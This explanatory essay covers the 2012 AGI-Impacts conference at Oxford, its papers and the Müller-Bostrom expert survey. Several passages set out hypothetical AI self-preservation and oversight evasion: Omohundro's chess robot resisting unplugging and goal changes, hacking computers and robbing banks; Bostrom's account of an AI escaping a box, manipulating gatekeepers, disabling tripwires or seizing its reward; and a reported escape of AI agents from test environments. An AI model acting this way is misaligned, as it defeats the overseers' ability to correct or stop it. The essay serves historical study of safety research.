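# The 2012 AGI-Impacts Conference at Oxford: Its Papers, Its Expert Survey and Its Part in Early AI Safety

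## What was the AGI-Impacts conference, and who took part?

AGI-Impacts was a two-day academic conference on the risks and consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with broad ability at or above the human level. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held it at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December 2012. FHI also hosted AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers trying to build such systems, at the same college from 8 to 11 December, and the two meetings largely shared an audience. Selected AGI-Impacts papers came out as a journal issue in 2014 and again, with new chapters, as a book in 2016. Attendees of the two meetings were the largest group of respondents in a survey of expert opinion on future AI, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the academic organisers of AGI-Impacts, carried out in 2012 and 2013.

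### The three groups

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Its website describes a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who worked on "big-picture questions for human civilization". In its early years it worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The staff also wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain as software) and began to publish on what Bostrom calls existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or that its prospects are permanently ruined. By the time of the conference, he was writing a book on superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

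In 2012 the AGI community was a small minority within AI research. Most AI researchers worked on specialised problems, and many avoided the term "AI" altogether. The AGI community wanted to return to the field's original aim of building a machine with general intelligence, and thought existing approaches were in principle good enough to achieve it in the foreseeable future. Its most active organiser, Ben Goertzel, ran an AI software company. He had helped to set up a small workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and in 2007 he announced the first full conference, to be held in Memphis the following March (Goertzel 2007, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008 Conference*).

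The Singularity Institute was a Californian non-profit that worked on the safety of advanced AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its researchers feared that an AI able to improve itself could become too powerful to stop, and would then pursue whatever goals it had, including badly chosen ones. People from the institute attended the Oxford meeting, and it offered a $1,000 prize for a safety paper, but it did not organise the event.

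People who were trying to build AGI invited in people who thought it might end in catastrophe, according to Müller (2014) in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the editorial to the journal issue. He thanked the AGI community for its openness to questions of security and credited it with having "initiated this connection", but he did not say who approached whom. Goertzel is an obvious candidate for go-between, since he already had ties to both groups. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, listed him as an adviser to the Singularity Institute, and Goertzel (2012) advertised both Oxford meetings together on the AGI mailing list.

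Both sides thought human-level AI was worth discussing as a real prospect, a premise that most AI researchers ignored, but they differed in how hopeful they were about it. When Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled people who had attended the 2011 AGI conference, about 85% of the 60 who answered expected AGI to benefit humankind, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. Müller argued that because human extinction was a possible outcome, even a 3% chance that the builders would succeed would justify research on the risks, much as a 3% chance of a crash would be reason enough to get off a plane.

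### What FHI asked for and what it got

Bostrom and Müller ran the academic side with help from the FHI fellows Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh handled the practical side. The sources disagree about the sponsors. Müller thanked the European Network for Cognitive Systems, Interaction and Robotics and Saving Homo Sapiens. The advance listing, PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, names AISB (a British society for AI research) and "AGI" instead. Müller was an organiser writing after the sponsors had paid, so his list is probably more reliable.

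The Future of Humanity Institute's *Call for Papers* listed questions about how to predict the impact of intelligent and superintelligent machines, which directions of research deserve more effort and which researchers should avoid, and how a field that cannot run experiments can stay rigorous. The last and most ambitious question was whether researchers could establish a rigorous study of methods for controlling AGI that would lead to "implementable security protocols".

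FHI received 39 submissions and accepted 11 of them (28%) after double-blind review, in which neither authors nor reviewers know the others' names. That is a respectable rate, but the call had asked only for abstracts of 400 to 800 words, so the reviewers were probably judging proposals more than finished papers. Most submissions were about risks rather than impacts in general, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title of the journal issue. Only one submission had "singularity" in its title or subtitle, which he took as a sign that the term had lost its standing among academics. He associated it with techno-optimism and the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

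The conference had two keynote speakers. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that even an AI with a harmless-looking goal, such as winning at chess, could become dangerous. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on computer security, presented the theory of his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*. As Müller summarised it, security has to develop into a wider discipline based on establishing and maintaining trust, which many parties, including state agents, undermine.

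Schneier had given a talk on the same theory in Amsterdam earlier in the year, and l33tdawg (2012) posted its abstract online in *Trust, Security and Society*. According to the abstract, people trust millions of other people, organisations and systems every day and barely notice that they do. Any such arrangement allows defectors to profit from other people's cooperation while abusing their trust. Societies keep them in check through four kinds of pressure: morals, reputation, institutions and security systems. The abstract does not mention AI, but the theory was awkward for an audience whose call for papers had asked for security protocols, since it makes technical security only one of the four pressures that keep people honest.

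### The builders' programme

AGI-12 was the larger event. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* gives its schedule, which shows how the two meetings fitted together.

| Day | AGI-12 | AGI-Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 8 December | Four keynotes; two sessions on cognitive architectures | |
| Sunday 9 December | Sessions on universal intelligence, conceptual issues, cognitive architectures and mathematical formalisms | |
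| Monday 10 December | Morning tutorials | Session 1, from 1:45 pm |
| Tuesday 11 December | Morning session on neuroscience; discussion of a common AGI roadmap | Session 2, from 1:30 pm |

FHI advertised AGI-Impacts as "immediately following" AGI-12, but on this timetable it took up two afternoons, with AGI-12 sessions on both mornings. The Oxford Martin School's event page, *Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a 10 am start on the Monday, which may just be when the whole day's events began. Anyone registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts free, so people building AGI could go to both by staying on after lunch.

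dblp's *AGI 2012* lists 38 papers in the proceedings. Sixteen came from the three sessions on cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies how perception, memory, attention, motivation and reasoning work together. Joscha Bach presented a new version of his MicroPsi architecture, Paul Rosenbloom presented two papers on the Sigma architecture, and Goertzel and his collaborators had three papers, on perception, pattern mining and language.

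Another six papers dealt with universal intelligence, a branch of theory built around Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program needed to describe it, so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so Hutter and his colleagues Joel Veness and Peter Sunehag presented work on approximating it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that are part of the world they act on. The neuroscience session had four papers, including Randal Koene's on how to work out what a neural circuit does from measurements of it. Neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, appear in only one title in the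 programme.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin gave two papers on safety at AGI-12, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" and "Decision Support for Safe AI Design". Judging by the titles, no other contributed paper at the conference was mainly about safety.

### Bostrom's keynote

On Saturday, the first day of AGI-12, Bostrom made the case for worrying about superintelligence to an audience of people trying to build AGI. His keynote, "The Superintelligence Control Problem", was scheduled right after lunch, before the first session of papers. The electronics magazine Elektor published an account of it in summer 2013, in an article titled *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?*

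Bostrom cautiously assumed that a superintelligence would eventually be able to do anything the laws of physics allow. This would be good for humanity if the system's goals served human interests, but an existential risk if its overriding goal were to turn all available resources into paperclips. He then divided the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivational control, which shapes its goals.

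He went through three methods of capability control and found a flaw in each. The first is to lock the AI in a box, with no robots and no internet connection. But the AI might hack its way out, or it might manipulate the people who talk to it, and the box is useless if nobody does. The second is to install tripwires that shut the system down when it does something suspicious. The designers would have to think of every suspicious act beforehand, and a clever enough system could find and disable the tripwires. The third is to reward good behaviour, but this gives the AI a reason to seize control of the reward, and in the worst case it would get rid of the humans who kept it from doing so.

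Motivational control was no easier. Bostrom thought human values were too complex and fragile for programmers to write directly into code. The alternative was to build a system that learns values over time, as people do growing up, though scientists do not really know how people do it. He considered this one of the more promising approaches and asked for more research on it. He concluded that none of the methods came anywhere near a guarantee.

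### Talks that never reached print

The conference had 11 accepted papers and two keynotes, and nine of these 13 items appeared in the journal issue. Schneier's keynote is one of the four that did not. Müller does not name the other three in his editorial, but two are probably talks by Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson, whom Sandberg (2012) had announced as paper presenters in *Volunteers for AGI12?*.

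Shulman's talk, "Could We Use Untrustworthy Human Brain Emulations to Make Trustworthy Ones", is listed in *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, a forum post on the first five talks FHI released on film. The other four speakers (Armstrong, Miles Brundage, Omohundro and Sandberg) all have papers in the journal issue. Robin Hanson, an economist, posted slides and audio of his Oxford talk, and later a video, in *Em Econ, London Style*, a notice for a London event on the economics of "ems", his word for emulated minds. The journal issue has only one paper on brain emulation, Sandberg's on ethics, so a reader who knows the conference only through that issue will underestimate how much of it concerned the subject.

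### How many people came

Müller gave two conflicting figures for attendance. In the editorial, he wrote that about 150 people took part in the main AGI meeting, AGI-12, and that the "vast majority" of them also came to AGI-Impacts. In the survey paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom counted 111 participants across both meetings. Seven of them came only for AGI-Impacts, which leaves 104 for AGI-12.

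The lower number deserves more trust because it is exact, comes with a breakdown, and counts the people the two men invited to take the survey. The figure of 150 is a round number in a paragraph of thanks, and may include helpers and casual visitors (Sandberg had offered volunteers free entry to all the talks), but neither text explains the difference. By either count, AGI-12 was smaller than the 2011 conference, for which AGI Conference's *AGI-11, 4th Conference on AGI* (2011) reported more than 200 registrations.

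Hardly anyone travelled to Oxford for the risk conference alone. Almost all of its audience had signed up for AGI-12, and Müller and Bostrom describe the vast majority of the combined group as doing technical work. The meeting therefore succeeded in its aim of putting safety questions to builders, but its own subject attracted very few people from mainstream AI or anywhere else.

### Was it the first?

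FHI's call for papers described AGI-Impacts as "the first conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", and Omohundro (2012) repeated the claim in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. It was the first conference with that name, but people had been meeting to discuss the subject for years, and many of them also took part in AGI-Impacts.

The AGI conferences held workshops on the implications of AGI from the start. AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications* lists a talk by Omohundro called "The Basic AI Drives", an early version of the argument he brought to Oxford. The workshop's organisers complained that people at futurist gatherings often discussed AGI without knowing enough of the technical work, a concern close to the reason for holding the two Oxford meetings side by side.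 In March 2009, AGI Conference's *The Future of AI* included Robin Hanson on its programme, along with a panel on "hard takeoff" (a sudden leap from human-level AI to something far beyond it) and a talk by the logician Selmer Bringsjord called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". Papers were reviewed anonymously, and the topics in the call for papers included whether machines smarter than humans would seize power. In August 2011, the AGI Conference schedule included half an afternoon on "Ethics of Advanced AGI", where Omohundro spoke about safe design and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute asked whether brain emulations could help people build AGI safely.

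The Singularity Summits, the Singularity Institute's public conferences, covered some of the same topics as AGI-Impacts. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions a poll on safer routes to AGI at a workshop of the 2009 summit. Armstrong (2012) spoke about AI prediction at the 2012 summit, in *How We're Predicting AI*, and returned to the subject in Oxford.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had also held an earlier meeting, the *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, from 14 to 17 January 2011 at two other Oxford colleges. Its themes were broader, including machine intelligence, what holds our experiences together and what forms intelligence can take. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that on 16 January participants filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how likely human-level AI was to end in existential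 catastrophe. The survey received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%, which implies some 85 people in the room. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* later described the meeting as an "AGI impacts conference", and FHI treated it as the previous conference in the series.

So the claim holds only in a narrow sense. AGI-Impacts had the backing of a university institute, a call for papers devoted entirely to the impacts and risks of AGI, double-blind review and a subsequent special issue of an established journal. None of the earlier meetings seems to have had all of these. However, Oxford's event page listed AGI-Impacts as "the second part" of AGI-12, so it was not quite a separate event. The AGI community's workshops had held much the same position since 2008.

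## What did the papers argue, and how have their arguments fared?

Nine of the AGI-Impacts talks became articles in "Risks of General Artificial Intelligence", a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Each paper met the submission deadline and passed a second review by Müller, who also checked the texts with plagiarism software.

Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the issue had about 20,000 downloads in the first year and included three of the journal's five most downloaded papers. As a result, the publishers suggested the 2016 book. However, the journal's page for *Risks of general artificial intelligence* shows that by 9 June 2015 Omohundro's article had 17,559 views, 82% of the total for the nine articles. Sandberg's had 2,020, and the other seven had 1,777 combined.

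Publicity explains much of the gap. The publisher made Omohundro's article free to read and sent out a press release headed *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (Omohundro, 2014) lists 17 web articles that followed. According to the journal's page, his article had only two citations by that date, the same number as András Kornai's, which had 62 views.

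### The chess robot

Omohundro's argument starts with the people who design autonomous systems. In excerpts from the article that he posted online, including *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he used Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as an example. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, but the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The control system therefore has to weigh expected harm against expected cost. According to a standard result in economics, an agent that makes such trade-offs consistently acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility. Omohundro argued that designers will try to make the system work this way because lives depend on it.

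In the formal version, the system receives an input S and takes an action A at each of N time steps. The rational action is the one that maximises

Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N)

The sum runs over every sequence of inputs that could still follow, U is the utility of a sequence, and P is its probability given the actions. With ten possible inputs, ten possible actions and 20 time steps, Omohundro's formula for the computation required gives about 2 × 10⁴¹ operations, so real systems have to approximate.

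In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro considered a robot of this kind whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. He derived its behaviour as follows:

- An unplugged robot wins no games, so the calculation favours stopping anyone who tries to unplug it. Nothing in the goal counts against killing that person.
- If someone changed the goal to include checkers, the robot would play less chess, so the calculation also favours protecting the goal from changes.
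- More computing power and more money (for chess books and tutors) would mean more wins, which makes breaking into computers and robbing banks worthwhile.
- Better algorithms pay off for the rest of the robot's life, so it should improve itself early, and eventually redesign itself completely.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless its goals explicitly count against it. He thought the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

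The most careful criticism of this argument appeared in the same issue. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) split an earlier version of the argument, from 2008, into two claims. They thought the first, that an AI *could* develop these drives, was nearly certain, since each step makes the robot better at chess and nothing in its programming prevents it. The second, that AIs very likely *would* develop them, needs extra assumptions.

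One argument concerns the pressure on an AI to become a strict maximiser of utility. In theory, others can exploit an agent that is not one by offering it a series of choices that leaves it worse off. But humans are not strict maximisers, and they rarely lose money this way repeatedly. An AI that was equally hard to fool would have little reason to change. It might even have a reason not to, because a strict maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, and a mistake in writing that function could be permanent. Armstrong and his co-authors also pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, however odd. Calling a system a maximiser therefore predicts danger only if its goals are fairly simple.

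The Iron Dome example answers part of this, since its designers push it to be rational and it does not have to make itself so. The example does not address the assumption about simple goals. Developers train today's leading models on human writing and feedback and do not write down a utility function, so it is unclear how closely these models resemble the chess robot. The weaker claim has held up better. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

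### Building outward from proof

Omohundro's remedy was mathematical proof. Engineers would write a formal model of a system's hardware and software, then prove within that model that the program keeps to certain limits. Early systems would provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under specified conditions, and improve themselves only in ways that preserved these limits. People would then use them to design and verify stronger and less restricted successors. He compared this to the wooden frame that supports a stone arch until the arch can stand on its own.

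Omohundro saw the main weakness himself: "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on." A system with a reason to break its limits would look for places where the model is wrong. His example was an attack in which one virtual machine extracted a decryption key from another on the same computer, using traces left in a shared cache. He therefore also wanted the system's goals to favour obeying the limits. He thought a very low probability of failure was the best anyone could hope for in the physical world, where a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory. He also conceded that the limits slow safe systems down, so they would need more resources than harmful ones to keep up.

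Omohundro has since become more insistent about the need for proof. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he called it "the only path that appears to be open to us". Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended the claim to AGI and argued that AI would soon make the approach feasible. An AI that nobody understands could still supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and people could check the proof without trusting the AI.

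AI has become good at writing proofs, as predicted. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days, according to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). But Fermat's theorem is about whole numbers and needs no model of the physical world. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, which is sympathetic to the approach, shows how much harder it is to model that world. Even if engineers prove that a car follows a set of safe-driving rules, the result depends on correct sensor data and on assumptions about how other drivers behave.

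### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly examined how far to trust predictions about AI. They sorted predictions into four types: timelines and outcomes ("AI by 2030"), scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans ("this method will work"), and general claims about the field or its obstacles. They then asked what each prediction was based on, which could be a causal model, a trend without a known cause, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert. Next, they looked for testable claims and hidden assumptions. For trends, they also asked whether the trend would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passed this test, but Kurzweil's much broader law of accelerating returns, which covers the evolution of life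 as well as technology, failed it.

| Prediction | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal (1955): ten researchers could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer | Plan | Very wrong, though it looked highly credible at the time |
| Hubert Dreyfus (1965): AI would run into trouble with ambiguity and context | General claim | Largely right, but he wrongly thought digital computers might be near their limit |
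| John Searle (1980): a program can imitate understanding without having any | General claim and scenario | Two implied predictions right, one too early to judge |
| Ray Kurzweil (1999): the state of technology in 2009 | Timelines and scenarios | 42% true or weakly true, which they found impressive |
| Omohundro (2008): AIs will develop drives | General claim | Good as a warning of what could happen, unproven as a forecast |

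The most instructive contrast is between the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus. The proposal came from leading experts who had built computers and broken the problem into sensible parts, while Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI who compared the field to alchemy. A reasonable reader in 1965 would have mistakenly trusted the experts over Dreyfus.

Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements by Kurzweil, working through them in random order. Kurzweil's own reviews had given him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that Kurzweil's model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement. In his editorial, Müller reports that all five predictions turned out "poor", a harsher verdict than the paper's.

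Searle also predicted that, other things being equal, a project using brain-like components would beat one using ordinary programming. Today's most capable systems run as programs on ordinary digital chips, which is evidence against his prediction.

A commenter on Armstrong's forum post *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* questioned the choice of these five cases, objecting that Dreyfus was probably included because he had turned out partly right, which would make outsiders look better than they are. The reply was that Dartmouth was also famous and had been very wrong. That is a fair answer to the objection, but five cases picked for their fame cannot show how reliable experts are in general.

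A companion study by Armstrong and Sotala provides better evidence on that question. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, institute researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years away, and predictions from the 1950s clustered there just as recent ones did. There was no evidence for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The institute concluded that nobody could confidently call AI near or far off.

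The 2014 paper gives a reason for such poor results. Forecasters can estimate how long hard work will take ("grind"), but not when someone will have a new idea ("insight"). It used the solution of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. A proof produced with AI settled the problem in November 2026. Engineering effort and computing power now seem able to produce insights as well, which makes the distinction less clear.

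### Giving a machine an ethical theory

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that follow ethical principles. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world.

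Other papers in the issue illustrate these points. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) noted that people disagree about the details of human values, so a programmer has no settled theory to install. He also observed that many moral conflicts arise because we have to act before we can think through the consequences, and a machine has the same problem. Omohundro's formula shows how quickly the calculation becomes unmanageable. As an example of the world's complexity, Kornai mentioned the inventor of freon, who could not have foreseen all the consequences of releasing it.

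Brundage went further and argued that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good social outcomes. One reason follows from Omohundro's article. Once designs for powerful systems are widely available, people who choose not to use a solution to machine ethics can make a safe system harmful with a small change to its utility function.

One reply is that a guarantee is too much to ask, since no other safety measure offers one. Brundage himself accepted that machine ethics could improve the odds. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, a later survey of the arguments, warns of risks but finds good initial reasons to pursue the field, including the chance of improving people's ethical behaviour as well as that of machines. Brundage's argument is compatible with this view because it counts only against relying on machine ethics by itself.

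### Can a machine reason its way to morality?

Kornai did want a guarantee. He estimated that safety from extinction would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best measurements in physics are good to about 12 digits, so he ruled out any physical lock and turned to mathematics, which can set limits on any agent however clever it is. No AI will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals. Kornai hoped to do the same for ethics, using an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. Put in the first person, it runs roughly like this:

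1. I do things voluntarily, for purposes of my own.
2. I therefore regard those purposes as good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I cannot pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them.
6. My ground for this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes, so other such agents have the same right.
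7. Every agent with purposes therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

In Gewirth's argument, an agent that accepts the first step and denies the last contradicts itself. If the argument is sound, it applies whatever the agent's utility function is. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Kornai accepted that human experience largely supports this thesis, but thought Gewirth's argument would override it for any AI able to follow the reasoning. His claim depended on someone first turning the argument into a formally verified proof.

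Many philosophers doubt that it can succeed. Kornai quotes Kai Nielsen, who wrote that the central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find the mistake. The sixth step is an obvious place to look, because I may need my freedom and want you to respect it without having to accept that your need for freedom gives me a reason to respect yours.

The bigger problem is that even a flawless proof would show only what a consistent agent must accept, while safety depends on what an actual agent does. A machine could still violate someone's rights, which is not impossible in the way that squaring the circle is, and the only penalty would be that it contradicted itself. Kornai conceded that this penalty is mild and that people live with contradictions all the time. He also worried that an AI might not recognise humans as agents with purposes, much as we do not recognise termites as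 such.

To illustrate his doubts about long proofs, he imagined offering a bet on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over some 20,000 pages. Anyone who pushed a button would win $100 if the proof had no bugs, and die if it did. He expected few takers, and wrote that a machine-checked version was "not yet in sight". The company Axiom Math announced one in October 2026, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem held, but the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so anyone who had pushed the button would have lost. The length of Gewirth's argument, 380 pages in full, is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to checking it, but translating its ordinary language into logic without losing the meaning still takes judgement.

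Kornai was still pursuing the idea in 2025, in his slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*. He suggested that it would not be hard to turn language models into agents that declare they can set their own goals, and that by declaring this they submit to Gewirth's principle. But developers can train a language model to declare almost anything, so the declaration would be weak evidence of how the model will act.

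### The other five articles

According to Müller's summary in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the remaining articles mostly proposed ways to build safer systems. Roman Yampolskiy asked how to stop agents from tampering with their own reward instead of doing the task, a problem close to the flaw Bostrom had found in control by reward. Ben Goertzel described an architecture called GOLEM that he thought might keep its original, benevolent goals while it made itself more intelligent. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov proposed that an AIXI-style agent learn its values from more "mature" systems instead of having a fixed reward.

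Ted Goertzel argued that progress so far had come from narrow AI but would depend increasingly on work towards general AI over the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years. The rise of general-purpose models fits that forecast. Sandberg asked whether an emulated brain, such as a copy of a laboratory animal's, could suffer and whether it would have rights.

### Dewey, Bishop and Müller's doubts

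In the two chapters added in 2016, Daniel Dewey and Mark Bishop disagreed about the risk from AI. Dewey took seriously the possibility of a fast, or "hard", takeoff and examined strategies for reducing the risk. Bishop saw no good reason to worry that AI would cause human extinction. By Müller's account, he held that machines will never have the abilities this would require, because they lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and that people should worry about dangers already on the way, such as military AI.

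The main question is whether a machine needs understanding to be dangerous. Searle also denied that programs understand anything, but he allowed that one might still behave exactly like a human. If he was right about that, Dewey's problem would remain even if Bishop's premise were true. AI's recent results in mathematics also suggest that machines can do work that once seemed to require insight, whatever they may lack. Bishop's worry about weapons doesn't depend on the answer, and Omohundro shared it. His article opens with military pressure to take humans out of the loop.

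Bishop believed superintelligence would never come, while Bostrom thought it likely. Müller thought that "both sides could be wrong", so researchers should study the consequences of superintelligence and also listen to the arguments about AI's limits. He criticised Bostrom's side for dismissing consciousness and meaning in a footnote, and he also criticised people who discussed only those traditional problems and ignored the progress AI had made.

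Müller was also unsure whether rigorous work on the subject was possible. Most proposals assume that a superintelligence will be an agent with goals, but it might have none, and he wondered whether anything could have real goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. In 2014 he warned that such research could end up looking like "theological speculation", and in the 2016 version he added "or ideological fervour". He was still wary of enthusiasm when he later surveyed the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, describing AI as a booming industry "on the edge of hype again".

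## What did the Müller and Bostrom survey find, and how far can it be trusted?

Bishop and Bostrom disagreed about whether superintelligence would ever come, and in 2012 nobody knew how common either view was among people who worked on AI. Müller and Bostrom tried to find out by sending a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Half of those who gave a date saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at 31%. Answers from people who had just attended the Oxford conference affected both figures considerably.

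### Whom they asked

The questionnaire went to four groups:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most were theorists, and many doubted that AI would make easy progress. The invitation reached them more than a year after the event.
- **AGI:** the participants of AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts. The organisers announced the poll at the meeting and carried it out about ten days later.
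- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The request went to the association's mailing list in April 2013, because the organisers could not get individual addresses.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. Most did technical work, and they were older than the average academic.

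People who knew the organisers were much more likely to answer. The response rate was 65% among the Oxford attendees and 49% among the Thessaloniki attendees, but 29% in the TOP100 group and 10% in the Greek association.

The questionnaire avoided the terms "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", since each might have put off some respondents or suggested a particular camp. It used a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". There were four questions:

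1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI?
2. By what year would there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science?
3. Once HLMI exists, how likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30?
4. If HLMI exists at some point, how likely is each of five outcomes for humanity in the long run, from extremely good to existential catastrophe?

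The first question was partly meant to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they named a year. Respondents could choose several approaches. Cognitive science ranked first with 48%, and artificial neural networks ranked fourth with 40%. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 46% of the Oxford attendees and by no one in the TOP100 group.

### What they answered

The dates and the chances of superintelligence in this table are medians, while the five outcome figures are means.

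| | AGI (Oxford) | PT-AI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72 of 111 | 43 of 88 | 26 of about 250 | 29 of 100 | 170 of 549 |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2022 | 2023 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2040 | 2048 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI by | 2065 | 2080 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
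| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 90% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Extremely good | 28% | 17% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 24% | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 23% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24% | 18% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

These figures come from the paper itself. AI Impacts' summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, instead gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for TOP100, which puts the 50% date for the most cited researchers ten years too early. This is probably a copying mistake, because the row is identical to the summary's row for all respondents.

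The answers varied widely around the medians. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, because the form accepted any year up to 5000. Respondents could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. This hardly matters for the 50% date, for which only seven people ticked "never", but 28 people, about one in six, ticked it for the 90% date. If those 28 answers are counted as later than any named year, the overall median falls at about the 60th percentile of the years given, so the true median is probably later than 2075.

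### How much the Oxford attendees changed the result

The Oxford attendees supplied 72 of the 170 responses, or 42%. Their median date of 2040 was also the combined median, while the other groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. They had an even larger effect on the question about superintelligence. Their median estimate was a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. No other group's median was above 60%, but the combined figure was 75%.

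Müller and Bostrom did not publish totals without the Oxford group. The group means allow a rough calculation if each one is weighted by its number of responses. For existential catastrophe, the three remaining groups give

(43 × 18% + 26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) ÷ 98 ≈ 12%

in place of the published 18%. (The same method applied to all four groups gives 17%, a small difference that rounding or a few blank answers could explain.) The two bad outcomes together fall less, from 31% to about 27%. The Oxford attendees were not gloomier across the board. They also gave more weight than average to an extremely good outcome, and put 52% on the two extremes combined, against 28% in TOP100.

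Removing the Oxford group does not quite undo its influence, because some people belonged to more than one group. They received a single questionnaire, but their answers counted once for each group they were in. The survey therefore had fewer than 170 respondents, and some Oxford attendees may still be present in the other three groups. The paper doesn't give the number.

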